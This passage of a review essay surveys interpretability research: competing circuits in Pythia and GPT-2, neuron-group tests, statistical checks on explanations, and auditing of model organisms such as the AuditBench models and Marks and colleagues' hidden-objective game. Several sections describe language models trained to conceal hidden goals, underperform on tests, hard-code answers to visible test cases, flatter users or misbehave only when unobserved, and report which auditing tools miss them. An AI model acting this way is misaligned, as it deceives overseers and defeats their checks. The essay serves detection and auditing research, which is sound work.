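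They found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score on the indirect-object task as training progressed, which suggests a partial solution. The complexity that a map needs may be a better indication of what a network has learned than the score is. Running the same kind of map on a random network would at least show when the map is too powerful.

### Different circuits in language models

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same ambiguity in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers kept this task fixed and varied how common the words were. In each model, they searched for circuits with ACDC three times in each of four frequency bands and a mixed condition, using the same settings for every search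 in that model. This gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared 36.6% of their combined edges on average, compared with 38.5% for two circuits from the same band. Repeating the search with new examples therefore changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band did.

These differences had little effect on performance. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

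To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first word. Disabling components confirmed that these two rules used different parts of the network. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the tests can detect different mechanisms.

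Some of the evidence for interchangeable circuits is weaker. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. They also swapped activations between bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time. However, these scores come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model. The answer may already be present there, so the swap could succeed however the model had found it.

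Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using circuit discovery would document it compatibly. He varied seven choices in the analysis, including the search objective, the replacement for a removed activation, the evaluation metric and the threshold for circuit size. Every option came from a published implementation, and he registered the plan before running the main experiment.

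The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers, and how many components it involved.

| What the analysts agree on in advance | Pairs of analyses with different statements |
|---|---|
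| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| The circuit's size, with the statement naming only the layers | 27.1% |

The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common attributed it to late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. Circuits of a given size still produced more consistent statements than random sets of edges did, so the search did better than chance.

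### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale argues that his circuits are not interchangeable because they are right on different examples. Two circuits agreed about 60% of the time on whether an example came out right or wrong. He corrects this for chance with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from chance. His value is 0.015.

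The studies compared different kinds of circuits. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's circuits had an average accuracy of 51% to 95%, depending on their size, and about a third of them had only 10 of the model's 32,491 edges. A circuit that gets half the examples wrong is a poor explanation of the behaviour, so its disagreement with another circuit is weak evidence that the model has two good explanations.

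Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's larger, more accurate circuits. But if two circuits are each right on 95% of examples and their errors are unrelated, they still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of examples. In that case, a low kappa means only that their few errors fall on different examples.

The same calculation weakens the evidence from Pythia. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. The circuits' average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The errors of the Pythia circuits may therefore be no more alike than those of Mahale's circuits.

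Much of the disagreement is thus about what "interchangeable" means. The Pythia circuits are interchangeable for someone who only needs a given accuracy on the task, but perhaps not for someone who wants to predict the model's answer to a particular prompt. Makou and colleagues give good reason not to infer that two circuits use different mechanisms just because their edges differ. Their title goes further, but two circuits can have the same accuracy and still work differently, as the XOR example shows.

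Mahale's percentages also need confirmation on other models and tasks. He tested one model on one task, more than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and 52% of the remaining circuits came from one of the four metrics.

### Groups of neurons that change an answer

Some demonstrations identify less than a full circuit. When the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested how much of such a group is needed. He used smaller models and his own groups of 12 neurons, so he could test all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each group.

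One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, replacing all 12 shifted the model's preference from the right answer to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing random neurons never caused this shift. In 17 of those 28 cases, replacing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to cause it.

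This does not necessarily mean that the model has two mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so any subset with a large enough total effect would change the answer. Suppose the model prefers "Scar" by a margin of 2, and each of six neurons lowers the margin by 1. Any three neurons are enough to change the answer, so two separate groups of three will each work. If the margin is 4, the change takes five neurons, and any two groups of five must overlap. Yavuz found the same pattern, with separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this finding is tentative.

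Yavuz's other experiment shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without containing the expected information. He selected 12 neurons that seemed to help a model choose the right capital city. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and he found no evidence that they carried information about the particular city.

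He also cites work by Chen and others, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. Each circuit was sparse and faithful, and in one of them no single edge was indispensable.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

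The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as an estimate, with stated assumptions and a measure of uncertainty. The researcher specifies which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed and how to measure errors. The error of an explanation *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer that *e* predicts),

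where *D* measures the difference between two answers. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the smallest *L*, apart from differences that the researcher has decided to ignore.

Another part of the remedy is to run the whole analysis on *B* random networks and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one experiment, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. They beat guessing at every layer, but did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. In another experiment, classifiers for parts of speech beat those trained on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain grammatical information, but the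 words themselves already provide much of it.

Comparison with a random network can show that an explanation captures nothing the model learned, but it cannot help choose between two explanations that both pass this test. To choose between them, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends asking more questions about the network. For example, in the four-unit XOR network, setting *h*₁ to 1 when both inputs are 0 changes the full network's answer to "true", but an explanation that includes only *h*₃ and *h*₄ predicts no change. Setting *h*₃ to 1 rules out the explanation that includes only *h*₁ and *h*₂ in the same way. Only an explanation with all four units predicts the result of every such intervention.

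Preferring the simpler circuit would not have helped, because both have two units. If no available intervention distinguishes the candidates, the researcher should report all of them. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

Mahale proposes a simpler rule for regulators. An analyst would list the defensible ways to do the analysis and file a statement only if a large enough share of them supports it. The most common statement about GPT-2 had 41% support, well below the most lenient threshold he considered, 80%. This rule would expose results that depend on an analyst's choices, but it could still allow a false statement if the analyses shared a flaw.

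### When several explanations are acceptable

On a pragmatic view, an explanation does not have to be the only correct one if it supports accurate predictions and useful interventions. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, holding that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. It still recommends the same statistical checks, because an explanation can seem useful by accident.

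The comparison with mechanics fits only some cases. The two formulations of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, but the two XOR circuits predict different results when someone intervenes on *h*₁. Either circuit is enough to predict the network's answers. An engineer who wants to stop the network from computing XOR needs to know both, because disabling *h*₁ and *h*₂ leaves *h*₃ and *h*₄ to produce the same answers.

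## Language models with implanted behaviours, from 2025

We can be certain what a network computes even when it has several valid circuits, as the XOR network did. Tests on large language models now rely on this. Researchers train a model to have an unusual behaviour, such as favouring one country in discussions of foreign policy, instead of planting a mechanism. They then check whether an investigator who doesn't know about the training can discover the behaviour. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

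The known answer in these tests is the model's behaviour rather than the mechanism that produces it. If an investigator reports that a model flatters its users, the report is right or wrong regardless of which circuit produces the flattery. Researchers can therefore test methods on models with 70 billion parameters, where nobody could plant or verify a complete circuit. But a success no longer confirms any claim about the model's internals, because a latent labelled "flattery" could help the investigator find the behaviour even if its direction were wrong. The investigator might also find the behaviour just by talking to the model, so an explanation method is useful here only if it improves on what conversation alone would reveal.

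### Trojans in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) had already run a test of this kind on an image classifier. They implanted 12 trojans, which are learned links between a trigger and a wrong label. The network labelled a photograph "bullfrog" if a smiley face was pasted anywhere in it, "ice cream" if it was given the texture of elephant skin, and "cicada" if it happened to contain a fork. The pasted and textured triggers worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the naturally occurring objects on 31% to 43%.

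A saliency map can highlight a trigger only if the trigger is in the image. Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on images containing a pasted trigger, and most still struggled to locate it better than an edge detector did. They also tested nine methods that need no examples of the trigger and instead construct images to push the network towards a chosen answer. For each method, 100 people used the constructed images to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people averaged no more than 50% with any single method. None of the nine methods worked reliably for texture triggers.

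Casper and colleagues point out that implanting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, so a trojan may be much easier to find than a real fault. Behaviours implanted in language models may be easier to find for the same reason.

### A blind auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that rates answers during training. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, which they used to see which latents were active as the model answered.

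The result shows that people with good tools can uncover a concealed objective in at least one model. It is weak evidence about which tools helped, because four teams are too few to separate a tool's effect from its users' skill, and the same people cannot repeat the game once they know the answer. In a later game by Taylor and others, the models deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

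Bricken and others replaced the human teams with agents, which are language models that choose their own next steps and can use tools. This made the exercise repeatable, because an agent starts each investigation with no memory of the last one. But they tested their agents only on the model organism that Marks and others had used, and testing on one model is not enough to tell whether a tool works in general.

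### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. The behaviours include giving only positive feedback to people who work at the AI company Anthropic, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

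The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Because many of the models readily disclosed their behaviour when prompted, the team then trained them to conceal it, using a milder and a stronger form of training. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two levels of concealment training give 56 models.

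The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in most settings it has one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses about the behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model in each setting, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
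|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, helper writes the prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, helper writes the prompts | 53.2% |
| Model continues an answer begun for it, helper writes the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, agent writes the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

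The three best tools are black-box, and they worked well only when a second language model, the helper, wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results together.

Five of the tools were white-box. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words, gave little benefit on any kind of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better. So did one of two tools that add a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. The average effect of the five depended on how the team had made the model:

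| Behaviour implanted with | Concealment training | Average effect of a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

The gain in the first row is an average over very different tools. Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate on these models by 11 points, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Some white-box tools are therefore more useful than the averages indicate, though the best black-box tool reached 86.6% on the same models.

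The results of the best tool, text continuation, are just as uneven. It succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of document-trained models, but its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. A likely reason is that a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will produce similar documents when asked to continue a text. The tool may be recovering the training material, which would not help with a behaviour that nobody had written documents about.

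With ten guesses, an agent could sometimes succeed by listing common worries such as flattery, so the absolute success rates probably overstate what it learned. This affects comparisons between tools less, because every setting allows ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder concealment training. Their published results include some of these 12 models, which may have favoured the tools in those results.

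### Evidence that the agent fails to use

Tools often surfaced good evidence without raising the success rate, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons for it.

Agents never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Without the helper, they identified only about 15% of cases involving behaviours that they reliably found with it. When agents could write the start of the model's answer, they often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

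A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with no extra tool, and in half of their runs they used the questions to test ideas from the reports. The reports raised successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs for the model that defers to mistaken users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 for the model that cares strongly about animal welfare. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to faults they didn't have, which led agents to follow false leads.

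The remaining difficulty is turning evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the visible test cases. The sparse autoencoder found latents related to the format of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but agents responded with generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sparse autoencoders did help with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, raising successes from 1 to 8 of 16 runs on the document-trained versions with milder concealment. Activation oracles reached 14, and two of the black-box tools reached 15.

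These scores therefore measure a tool together with the agent that uses it. The low score for sparse autoencoders shows that their latents are hard to interpret, even after the team filtered out the incoherent ones. The latents may still contain useful information, because Haiku 4.5 might miss a clue that a more capable model or an experienced researcher would follow up. A fairer assessment would report both how often a tool's output contains the evidence and how often an agent reaches the right answer.

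### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

The other threat to these tests comes from the models. Researchers usually implant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model on new data. If all the new data concern one subject, fine-tuning may leave traces in the model that ordinary training would not.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. For each of the first five word positions *j*, they calculated the average difference in a middle layer's activations,

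δ̄ⱼ = average over texts of [*h*ⱼ(fine-tuned) − *h*ⱼ(original)].

Differences that depend on a particular text tend to cancel in this average, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model makes on any input. The team translated this shift into words, and also amplified it and added it to the activations while the model generated text. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the translation included words such as "culinary". With the amplified shift added, the same model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by starting a scientific guide to baking.

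They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and graded its description of the fine-tuning on a scale from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required only the broad subject, such as cake baking, while higher grades required details.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or above | Grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
| No traces, and 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

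The subject of the training data can be read from a few words of irrelevant text, which suggests that the models are poor stand-ins for naturally trained ones. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. For five false-fact behaviours, the team also compared the finished model with a version from before chat training. The difference between these two also included all of the chat training, but the narrow subject was just as easy to identify.

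Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring cakes, even before it has read anything relevant. To test this, they removed the shift by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ̄ with the original model's component at every position. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they tested. In two of the three, predictions on ordinary text improved, as one would expect if the shift came from overfitting. The third model had changed so much that replacing its activations along any realistic direction made its predictions somewhat worse.

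Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade was no longer above 2. But the mixing also weakened the false facts, especially in a small Llama model, so the agents may have done worse partly because there was less to find.

### The same behaviour from different training methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated the strength of a behaviour from the method used to implant it. They used three harmless behaviours: treating eight false claims about cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained models to show each behaviour in seven ways, adjusting the amount of training until the behaviour was about equally common across them. Nearly all the versions of a behaviour were within 6 percentage points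 of a common reference model. With two base models of about a billion parameters and some repeat runs, this produced 61 models.

Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model on conversations, documents or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh, which is more realistic, edits the data for one stage of the base model's original training, so the model learns the behaviour along with everything else at that stage. The team also made 96 models by distillation, which trains a new model on the written answers of one that already has the behaviour.

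They applied four white-box tools to the models: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that allows for differences between layers. They tried sparse autoencoders as well, but found little valid signal and left them out of the main results. For activation oracles, the share of attempts that identified the behaviour was:

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Behaviour identified |
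|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, as part of the original training stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average of all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model fine-tuned on preferred answers | 6.0% |

A tool tested only on standard model organisms would thus seem to work much better than it does on models that behave the same way but were trained differently. Integrated training was not always the hardest case, since the logit lens worked comparatively well on the Italian-food version. The integrated method also uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so its low score may come partly from that kind of data rather than from the timing. The distillation results also suggest this, because students of preference-trained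 teachers were hard to interpret whether or not the teacher's training had been integrated.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distilled models are harder to interpret because fine-tuning data often have an unnatural style that the tools detect. A distilled model learns only from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it acquires the behaviour without the style. Their explanation fits the view that narrow training data leave traces, but they did not test it directly.

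Szablewski and colleagues' results on mixing are less consistent with that account. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour clearly harder to identify in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. But the logit lens, which is closer to Minder and colleagues' method, tended to score lower after mixing. Part of the disagreement may arise because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant, whereas mixing in the earlier experiments weakened the behaviour as well as the traces.

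The rankings of training methods also changed with the behaviour and the base model. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain most of the variation. All of these models are small and their behaviours are benign, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a behaviour like deception in a large model.

### Criteria for a valid model organism

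Matching the strength of a behaviour still leaves room for other differences. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, describe two of the cake models that show the behaviour about 71% of the time. One responds normally to everyday questions, while the other repeats itself. They propose that a valid model organism should meet three conditions:

- It shows the intended behaviour when it should, and not otherwise.
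- It keeps the original model's knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
- Its written reasoning and its activations on ordinary prompts look like the original model's.

They checked 11 earlier projects, including AuditBench and the auditing game. All measured how often the implanted behaviour occurred, but none fully measured conversational quality. This tally slightly understates the earlier work, since Sheshadri and colleagues report some checks on whether their models still follow instructions.

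Damage to a model can also make an implanted behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A single success rate may therefore reflect both damage, which can make a test too hard, and traces of the training data, which can make it too easy.

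Wang and colleagues trained new models to give biased answers to medical questions, for example by choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among models with this bias, the Jacobian lens recovered more information about the bias from those that had kept more medical knowledge. Among models biased by gender, it recovered less from those with better conversational quality. The criteria can identify a doubtful test case, but they don't provide a formula for correcting its score. The evidence is also correlational, and training models to score well on the criteria might not make them more realistic.

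Their practical advice partly contradicts that of Minder and colleagues, who recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as the behaviour can survive. In the medical models, mixing in chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added data. Those models showed almost no readable traces to begin with, so mixing had nothing to fix. It seems better to measure the traces first and mix in other data only if they are present. Wang and colleagues prefer to move the weights part of the way back to the original:

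*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*_original + *q* *W*_trained.

Lowering *q* from 1 made one of the medical models more like the original on each measure, and the bias stayed about as common until *q* reached 0.6.

AuditBench does not always meet the first and most basic criterion. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, needed reliable test cases for a new auditing method, so they checked 13 AuditBench models against preregistered conditions. On prompts meant to trigger its implanted behaviour, each model had to show the behaviour more than half the time, and more often than the ordinary version did by a margin confidently above 20 percentage points.

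Seven of the 13 passed. The failures included flattery, self-promotion, deference to mistaken users and the secret loyalty to Russia. Some of these behaviours are subtle by design, and an ordinary chatbot may already flatter people, which would make the second condition hard to meet. The check tested smaller companion models based on Qwen3-14B, not the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every Llama model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did, but this is a weaker standard than either registered condition.

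As with planted features, an investigator who fails to report a behaviour that the model rarely shows may be describing the model correctly.

### What a success rate supports

If the same agent uses two tools on the same models, with the same number of guesses, the difference in success rates is good evidence of which tool helps that agent more on models made that way. AuditBench supports several such comparisons. For example, text continuation is far more effective on document-trained models when a helper writes varied prompts.

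All 56 models have an implanted behaviour and the agent knows that it is looking for one, so the success rate does not estimate how often the tool would find a hidden behaviour in a deployed model. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and must also consider false alarms, which the success rate does not count. An agent can also be marked wrong for reporting a real problem in the base model that nobody implanted.

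Even the ranking of the tools may not carry over to other models. Among AuditBench's document-trained models, white-box tools helped on average when concealment was milder but hurt when it was stronger. Black-box tools can also fail. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. They tried ten ways of getting the models to reveal this, including starting the answer for the model and changing the persona. The trained models revealed the behaviour no more often than normal models appeared to.

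The tools that worked best in these experiments usually compared the model with an earlier version. A developer has earlier versions of its own model, but an outside auditor may not, and there may be no single version from just before an unwanted behaviour appeared. Szablewski and colleagues found that activation oracles and the logit lens generally did worse without such a comparison. Evaluations should therefore report the training method, the strength of the behaviour and the model versions available to the investigator alongside a tool's success rate.

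## Evidence for explanations of frontier models, to late 2026

No verifier can yet certify a circuit in a frontier model, and nobody implanted most of the behaviours that worry its developers. Investigators can still collect evidence by altering the model's internals and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies, or by using the explanation to predict what the model will do on new inputs. They can also test the explanation method on another behaviour of the same model whose cause they already know.

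### Attribution graphs and their stand-in model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explained two of Anthropic's language models by building simpler stand-ins for them. They replaced each model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output from a few active latents. In this design, latents at one layer also contribute to the predictions for all later layers:

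*ŷ*_ℓ = Σ over layers *k* ≤ ℓ of *W*_(k→ℓ) *a*_k,

where *a*_k holds the latents at layer *k* and *ŷ*_ℓ is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on each token (a word or word fragment), but its reconstruction error was still 21.7%. The error for an 18-layer research model was 11.5%. The stand-in model chose the same next token as that original model on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

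To explain a particular response, the team adds "error nodes" to the stand-in model to supply whatever the latents miss. If an MLP's output is 10 and the latents supply 8, an error node supplies the other 2. The team also freezes the attention patterns at their values from the original run. These adjustments guarantee that the stand-in gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

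An attribution graph shows how the active latents, the words of the prompt and the error nodes contribute to one another and to the output. With attention frozen, the input to each latent is the sum of the contributions on its incoming edges, which is a local form of completeness. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't explain any influence that starts there. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. The full graphs are too large to read, so the team prunes them to about a tenth of their nodes, which loses roughly another 20% of the explained behaviour.

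Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe come from that quarter. In one failure of the method reported in *Circuit Tracing*, the model refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling, but the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. A safety team would most want to understand unusual inputs like this, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to fit them badly.

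### Interventions on the original model

A graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a shortcut that skips "Texas". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" latents, the "Texas" latents weakened, the "say a capital" latents hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

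Another experiment tested where in the text a latent affected the output. The model ended a couplet with "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it", and latents for "rabbit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing them and adding "green" changed the last word only when the researchers intervened at the line break, which is good evidence of planning in this poem. The team found such latents in about half of the poems it examined.

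The researchers labelled and grouped the latents before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Other choices favoured the graphs. The researchers usually changed many latents at once, and they tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also suppressed latents by setting them to negative values, which these latents never take in an ordinary run. Such an intervention can change the output by a route the model does not normally use, as with the dormant pathways that Makelov and others described.

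Ameisen and colleagues measured the agreement more systematically. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. They also made the same changes to the stand-in and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The evidence is therefore stronger for a link between neighbouring steps than for a long chain from prompt to answer.

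### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that needs no stand-in. The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to an activation would alter what the model says, at that point or later, on average over many contexts. For layer ℓ it uses the matrix

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*_ℓ(*t*),

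where *h*_ℓ(*t*) is the activation at position *t*, *h*_final(*t*′) is the final activation at the same or a later position, and the average covers positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ and applying the model's own output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The top few serve as the description. Nobody has to label a direction by reading examples, which removes one source of error in work with sparse autoencoders.

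The lens misses any direction that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, because the effects average to zero. It also covers only single-token concepts, although the team describes extensions to phrases. Its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

Gurnee and colleagues checked the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by swapping the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and gave the country's old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the text. This last result works as a control, because an intervention that had damaged the model, or changed everything connected with Spanish, would have disturbed the writing too.

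The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with colleagues, describe this experiment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned. They report that the directions the lens finds account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. The lens may capture what the model is ready to put into words, but it misses most of what a layer represents.

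### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) describes a large test based on this idea. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was given a short function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses contained this kind of mistake. The parameter names caused the problem, since only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake when *max* and *min* were renamed *a* and *b*.

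An automated investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, found thousands of such cases. It read 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations, picked out unexpected behaviours, and tried about 10 to 15 edits on each. The team turned the results into claims that a given edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they involve edits the investigator chose to try. After filtering, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

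Another language model, the predictor, read the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tools were activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary prose. These are the AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

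| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Changing the number of calls, the amount of text each call covered, or the model from Gemma to the smaller Qwen3-8B made no difference. The finding is more credible because members of the team had helped build two of the three kinds of tool.

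The predictors did use what the tools returned. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 answered more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. In one case, Gemma had filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user never mentioned, copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter. More generally, the descriptions tended to mention both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

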